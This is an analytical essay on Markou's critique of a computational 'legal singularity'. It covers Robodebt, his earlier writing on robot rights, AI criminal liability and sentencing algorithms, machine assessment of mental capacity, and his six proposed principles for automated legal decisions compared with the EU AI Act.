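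Robodebt used division, not machine learning, so it is evidence about automated government in general but provides little evidence about what modern AI would do. It also doesn't test Markou's central claim, which is about systems that get the answer right. Aidid and Alarie could even cite Robodebt in support of their own argument, since a woman with an instant and reliable source of legal knowledge would have learned at once that her bill had no basis in law.

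The Robodebt scheme supports what Markou says about upstream choices. Once officials had decided to treat a yearly average as fortnightly income, they had settled thousands of cases before anyone opened a file. The scheme fits less well with what he says about friction, because litigation corrected the error only about three years after the public had spotted it. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. It settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero in 2020.

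### Did Aidid and Alarie misread him?

Markou complains that Aidid and Alarie put him in the wrong group. He says that he and Deakin made a structural claim, about how legal decisions connect to one another and how the law revises its own categories, and never claimed that law has an essence beyond the reach of computers. He distinguishes this from Hildebrandt's argument about text, which is that people can contest what a law means because natural language is ambiguous, and that computer code would take that away. Markou's argument doesn't depend on whether machines can interpret language, which is sensible now that they do it so well. He also separates himself from Weber, who judges the singularity by particular principles, while Markou asks what kind of system it would be.

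The 2020 book partly supports him. The abstract of *Ex Machina Lex* calls it urgent to maintain "law's system-boundary with technology", which is a structural concern. In their opening chapter, Deakin and Markou warn that replacing legal reasoning with computation would subordinate the rule of law to a "rule of technology". They also accuse LegalTech of assuming that law has a pure essence, so each side has accused the other of the same mistake.

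But the same chapter contains the kind of argument that Aidid and Alarie attribute to Markou. It quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that the social sciences depend on a "situation-specific understanding of meaning" that only interpretation can provide. Deakin and Markou then consider what follows if mathematical logic cannot capture that understanding in law. A reader could fairly take this as a claim that legal reasoning has something computers lack. Aidid and Alarie therefore had a basis for attributing this argument to Markou, although they overlooked another of his arguments. The 2026 paper drops the claim about what computers lack, which improves the paper.

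Bennett Moses had partly anticipated the new thesis in the 2020 book, where she ended her chapter by saying that it was hard to imagine making law fully computable "without changing the nature of law itself".

### Better or worse

Even if Markou is right that the singularity would not be law, it might still be an improvement. A rider who received her holiday pay automatically would have little reason to care whether a follower of Luhmann called the system legal. Markou accepts this. He writes that whether the substitute is better or worse is a separate debate worth having, though he thinks Aidid and Alarie don't offer it. That seems unfair, because they promise in their subtitle to make law "radically better", and most of their case would survive if they agreed not to call the result law.

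The label also depends on accepting Luhmann's theory, and on knowing how much friction a system can lose before it stops being law. Markou refers to a "tipping point" but doesn't say where it is. Most drivers who get an automatic speeding fine pay it without a hearing, and few people doubt that the fine is law. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks a related but more useful question, whether law made by AI could have the legitimacy of law made by humans, which bears directly on whether anyone ought to obey it. He sets aside accuracy, transparency and accountability as "easy" problems because people can at least imagine solving them.

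Markou draws on the legal theorist Gunther Teubner to move from description to criticism. On this view, modern societies cope with very different problems because law, science and the economy each work by their own logic, and it is dangerous for one to take over another. Markou sees computation as taking over law in this way, while admitting that it isn't a social system in Luhmann's sense. The argument is very abstract, which makes it difficult to weigh the value of keeping social systems separate against a concrete interest such as a rider's holiday pay.

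His point about hidden discretion is much stronger. Markou argues that the singularity would only move discretion, which its supporters promise to reduce. When a court uses a risk score, part of the judge's discretion passes to the people who chose the factors, set the thresholds and selected the training data, and to the officials who bought the program. A defendant can appeal against a judge's reasons but has no obvious way to appeal against a choice of training data. Changing the rule later may also mean replacing a whole computer system and retraining the staff, when a good argument might once have been enough.

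He argues that such systems harm equality because they serve people whose lives fit the available data. In the Robodebt example, averaging was accurate for the man with steady pay but wrong for the woman who lost her job, and she was the one who needed the benefit. Such a person experiences her loss as a series of administrative steps and may find no single decision to challenge. The systems also harm democracy because important choices are made in procurement and supplier contracts, which voters and legislators rarely examine. Robodebt suggests that choices can escape this scrutiny even without suppliers, since a government department used its own formula.

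These are good reasons to worry, but they are not purely structural. The effects on equality and democracy may follow from how the system works, as Markou says, but he needs the principles of equality and democracy to call them bad, which brings him closer to Weber than he admits. Relying on those principles also makes his case a matter of degree. He expects Aidid and Alarie to answer that better audits and public control of procurement could solve the problem, and he calls that answer "not unreasonable". If those measures could solve it, a computational system might be tolerable whether or not it was law.

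### Who pays for the friction?

Structured friction takes money and time, and people don't have equal amounts of either. The woman with the false debt of A$2,600 could easily spend more than that on a lawyer, so her right to contest it was worth little until a class action spread the cost over many people. A delivery company can treat three years of appeals as a business expense, while the rider may have changed jobs by the time she wins. This is Alarie's point about well-advised parties, and Markou only partly answers it. He replies that access to procurement and model design is even more unequal than access to the courts. That is probably true, and it's a reason to distrust the alternative, but it doesn't make the courts cheaper.

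Markou would do better to separate the safeguards and delays he groups together. Appeals, reasons for decisions, and a pause before the government collects a debt all protect the weaker party, but a year's wait for a hearing mostly protects whoever has the money in the meantime. Markou is right that argument takes time, but nothing in Luhmann's theory requires it to take that long.

AI might also make disputes cheaper without removing friction from the law. Alschner thinks that large language models may do more for universal legal literacy than anything before them, and regrets that Aidid and Alarie say so little about them. A model that helped the woman write her objection would leave the tribunal, the reasons and the appeal in place. Her overall costs might not fall, though. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that features of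 the legal system may keep AI's abilities from lowering bills. If legal work does become cheap, Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, expects that courts may face a heavier burden and that precedent in some fields could shift faster. AI would then increase both the number of disputes through which the law develops and the uncertainty the rider faces.

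## What rules and limits does he want for AI?

Markou urged lawmakers to prepare for AI long before he proposed rules for it. In four essays for The Conversation in 2017, he mostly asked questions and trusted that answers would emerge through the law in time. By 2026 he feared that automation would remove the legal means of finding those answers, and he set out six principles for protecting those means.

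### Robots with rights and robots with guilty minds

In *Robots and AI could soon have feelings, hopes and rights*, from February 2017, Markou imagines robots that carry exact digital copies of human brains. He asks whether a contract signed by Jane Smith would also bind a copy of her that has all her memories. If every copy gets a vote, a rich candidate could manufacture voters. If the copies share one vote, Jane's vote counts for less each time someone copies her. Markou leaves these questions open, but he thinks that anyone who takes liberal human rights at face value must almost certainly extend them to sophisticated AIs.

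That conclusion follows only for the robots he imagined, which he assumed have feelings. A program might be sophisticated without feeling anything, and a legislature would need some way to tell which programs have feelings.

A European Parliament committee had just voted 17–2 to begin drafting rules for robots, including "electronic personhood" for the most advanced. Markou called this a start, but he wanted society to deal first with a "democratic deficit", since nobody had ever voted on whether they wanted the future Silicon Valley was building. He didn't say how such a decision would work. Electronic personhood never became law, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

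In April, Markou (2017) considered how criminal law would apply to AI. A serious offence usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*), such as an intention to harm, as well as a prohibited act. He argues that a robot that killed someone would have committed "technically only half a crime", because its intention would be so hard to prove. Prison would also mean little to a machine that doesn't age or miss anyone. He gives the real example of a bot that two artists built to buy random goods on the dark web. Its purchases included a counterfeit Louis Vuitton bag and ten ecstasy pills. Markou thinks the artists may be liable, and wonders whether it matters if the bot "decided" on the purchases itself.

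Under English law, a machine is not a legal person and can't commit an offence, so courts look for a person or company behind it. Three days after the University of Cambridge posted the essay, trading software in Singapore sold a cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price because of a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller's right to the money depended partly on whether it had known that the price was a mistake. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because the software only did what its code dictated. This approach is harder to use with machine learning, where the programmer may have had no particular behaviour in mind.

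The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered how rules about knowledge and intention apply to AI in a 2025 discussion paper. It also discussed, but did not recommend, giving AI legal personality to address harms for which nobody would otherwise be liable. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, concluded that existing English private law can handle harms caused by AI. Private law decides who pays compensation, so that conclusion does not answer Markou's question about crime.

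Markou saw the problem of guilty minds eight years before the Law Commission's paper, but no robot has yet been a defendant. In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament instead put responsibility for driverless cars on companies. The person in the driving seat is not responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the car answers to a regulator. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch favour a similar approach in the 2020 book. In Deakin and Markou's summary, Abbott and Sarch take the idea of punishing AI seriously because the law already punishes companies, but they conclude that it would be an overreaction. They would rather create new crimes of negligence in designing, operating and testing AI.

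### Brain implants and secret scores

In his next essay, which Scientific American reprinted as *Neuralink Wants to Wire Your Brain to the Internet*, Markou calls Neuralink's plan "probably a bad idea". He objects that it would mean brain surgery on healthy people, though Neuralink's first patients were people with paralysis. He also objects that governments, advertisers and hackers would want access to the implants, and wonders whether governments might one day make them compulsory at birth. He suggests that lawyers may need a field of "Cognitive Law", but asks lawmakers only to start considering the questions early. A little of the law he imagined now exists. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and Colorado extended its privacy law to neural data in 2024.

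He makes firmer demands in *Why using AI to sentence criminals is a dangerous idea*, published on 16 May 2017 in response to the *Loomis* case. He wants courts to establish the context and purpose in which they use such software, and who oversees it. He says an open-source version of COMPAS that outsiders could review would be an improvement, but that governments should raise standards in the justice system before handing responsibility to algorithms. He also cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants in one Florida county as high-risk far more often than white defendants.

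Sentencing scores were already old when Markou presented such tools as a new trend. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, an algorithm has scored offenders in England and Wales since the late 1990s, and judges see the result in pre-sentence reports. A person could work through its instructions by hand. The secrecy in *Loomis* therefore came from a company's trade secret rather than from AI, and courts could end it by refusing to use secret formulas. In 2017, Markou asked only whether a "smart" system might bias the judge. He later objected that even an open and fair score changes the judge's job.

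### Guilds, Luddites and Uber

*The Law-Technology Cycle and the Future of Work* (Deakin and Markou, 2018) explains why Markou expected the law to catch up. He and Deakin argue that law and technology each develop by their own logic but also shape each other. Patent and company law help inventions reach the market, and the law later adapts to the consequences, usually after a delay. Deakin and Markou reject the idea that outdated laws must simply give way to new technology, and they are almost as doubtful that regulators can repair a technology as if it had a design fault.

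Their main example is the English apprenticeship system. A statute of 1562 barred people from practising a trade unless they had served a seven-year apprenticeship. In *Hobbs v Young* (1689), a court applied this to a merchant who hired clothmakers, because he owned the business even though they did the work. But judges held that the statute didn't cover trades that had not existed in 1562, such as cotton spinning. In 1811 the Lord Chief Justice refused to convict an unqualified mill owner, largely because the rule would have applied to valuable mills belonging to "the first families in this kingdom". Parliament repealed the rule soon afterwards.

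The Luddites, who broke machines in the same decade, targeted employers who violated the trade's rules, not technology in general. Deakin and Markou explain that the attacks peaked when Nottinghamshire magistrates refused to enforce minimum wages. The authorities crushed the movement, but by the 1850s unions were bargaining with employers in some of the same trades. Deakin and Markou trace modern labour law partly to this resistance. The sequence doesn't prove that the Luddites' resistance led to union bargaining, which came forty years too late to help the knitters of 1811.

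Deakin and Markou compared the merchant in *Hobbs* with Uber, which argued it was only an intermediary between drivers and passengers. They wanted courts to keep applying protective laws to what a company does, whatever it calls itself, and they thought arguments like Uber's were becoming less likely to succeed. The Supreme Court later sided with Uber's drivers, though not with Deliveroo's riders. Deakin and Markou were also fairly hopeful about Bitcoin, because its public ledger lets investigators trace stolen coins and an old banking rule, that the first money into an account is the first out, can settle which coins are tainted.

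### Who should judge mental capacity?

In *Capacitas Ex Machina* (2020), Markou and Hands call machine assessment of mental capacity a "Red Line" for AI.

In England and Wales the law presumes that an adult can make her own decisions, including unwise ones. An assessor who thinks otherwise must show that an impairment of the mind or brain prevents her from understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it or communicating a choice. Any one of these is enough. Community Care Inform's *Case law and the process of assessing mental capacity* stresses that capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not sell his house. If he lacks capacity for the sale, others decide in his best interests.

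Weighing information is the hardest ability to judge. In 2015 a London hospital asked the Court of Protection, which handles these disputes, whether it could give dialysis to a woman who was refusing it after a suicide attempt. Psychiatrists told the court that she could not weigh the information properly. The judge decided that she could, and that she was giving weight to things many people would not, so she was free to refuse the treatment.

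Markou and Hands consider brain scans and software that detects mental states, but they think machine assessment is infeasible "at least for now", partly because programmers would struggle to capture what clinicians know. A scan also can't settle the legal question, because it may show damage without showing whether the damage prevents the patient from making the particular decision. The practical objection is weaker than in 2020, because a language model can now ask a patient what she understands about dialysis and follow up on her answers. Training such a model remains difficult because its developers would have to rely on assessors' past verdicts, some of which were wrong.

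Their second claim is that people should make the decision even if machines could. They draw on the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in 1976 that computers ought not to do some things, even if they can. Markou and Hands say that capacity should be "assessed and imputed by members of that community", meaning the one the person belongs to. Otherwise a machine would be judging human experience "within a social reality it cannot access". This last reason still depends on what machines are unable to do, so it would fail if they gained that access. A better reason is that a finding of incapacity takes away someone's authority over part of her own life, and she should be able to question whoever made that finding.

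But people make this decision badly. *Mental capacity in practice part 1* (Beale, Lee-Davey and colleagues, 2024) describes significant problems in understanding and applying the test after more than 15 years. In a 2004 study of hospital inpatients by Vanessa Raymont and colleagues, researchers judged that 50 of the patients they interviewed lacked capacity, but the clinical teams had noticed only 12 of them. According to the NHS, the assessor is often the professional who recommended the treatment. This gives her a reason to look harder at a refusal than at a consent. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* also points to racial disparities in whom doctors refer for assessment, and suggests AI as a check.

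These errors are a good argument for letting a machine flag patients for a second assessment, but not for letting it make the finding. A program that alerted a ward that "this patient agreed to surgery but couldn't say what it was for" might have caught many of the 38 patients the teams missed. People should also stay in charge of the test because a model trained on assessments from the 1990s would carry forward that period's understanding of people with mental disabilities. Bartlett observes in *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005* that legal and social understanding has changed fundamentally since then.

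### Six principles for automated decisions

In 2026 Markou proposed six design principles for computer systems that affect people's legal position. Suppose a council uses software to look for housing benefit fraud. The software flags a woman because three irregular payments reached her bank account in one month. They came from her brother, who was repaying a loan.

Markou wants her to be able to contest the infrastructure as well as the result. She could argue, before a body that neither the council nor its supplier controls, that the software should not treat irregular payments as a sign of hidden income at all. If she wins, other people who get occasional money from relatives would benefit too.

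Markou also wants officials to justify their decisions with reasons rather than scores. An official could not stop the claimant's benefit by writing that she scored 81 out of 100. The official would have to explain why the payments counted as income, how much the score influenced the decision and why other explanations were rejected. Markou would let officials use the score as a prompt to start examining those questions.

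A compulsory pause between the flag and any penalty would give her time to respond. Markou doesn't say how long it should be. He accepts that some emergencies call for speed, but he thinks whoever wants to skip the pause should have to justify doing so.

Detection, decision and enforcement would stay separate, so a responsible person would have to act at each step and the flag alone could not stop her payments. If she appealed, she would have a "right to a second system", a review by a different body using a different system. Markou writes that running her data through the same model again would be "a loop" rather than an appeal.

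Somebody also chose three payments as the threshold. The software would flag more honest people at two and miss more fraud at four. Markou thinks such choices need public scrutiny comparable to that for a change in the law. Here, that might mean the council publishes the threshold and consults on it. He leaves open how this scrutiny should work, but he doesn't want a vote on every measurement. His February 2017 essay described the same problem, a democratic deficit, in much less practical terms.

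Finally, she could explain the loan in her own words. If the form offered only "wages", "benefits" and "other income", she could record that none of these fitted, and the council would have to treat this as a legal claim rather than a mistake on the form.

### How far EU law goes, and what the principles would cost

The EU's AI Act already covers some of this. It classes AI as high-risk if judges use it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, but not if it only does office work such as removing names from judgments. Its preamble says that humans must still make the final decision. Software that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits is also high-risk. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing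 the main duties.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. People whom a decision significantly affects will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which comes close to Markou's demand for reasons. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system, but they don't have to consult the public about a threshold. The Act doesn't give anyone a right to a second system or a fixed pause before a penalty. The UK has no equivalent statute, but its data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a significant decision is fully automated. That right protects the woman in the example much less if an official approves the software's flag after a glance.

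Some critics think even the EU's rules go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites the European Commission's estimate that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain systems.

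Markou's principles would cost more, mainly because they require more staff. If software produced 100,000 flags a year and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. At £50,000 per employee, that is £1.5 million a year, or £15 a flag. This seems a reasonable price for not wrongly stopping someone's rent money, but that figure doesn't include appeals or the second system. An official with half an hour for each file may also start to approve whatever the software suggests.

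Markou admits that his demand for reasons would substantially limit the use of automated systems, and says "That is the point". He also concedes that independent review costs more than an internal appeal, and that lawyers would need new expertise to argue about how a model works. He is less convincing when he says the principles propose no new institutions. Existing tribunals could hear the woman's appeal, but few of them could examine how a supplier built its software, and a body that could do so would need funding.

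The pause before a penalty needs a limit that Markou doesn't spell out. The pause helps the woman if her benefit continues while she explains the loan, but a similar delay would harm her if she were waiting for a first payment. A council could approve clear claims automatically within minutes, but still require an official to give written reasons and wait several weeks before taking any money away.
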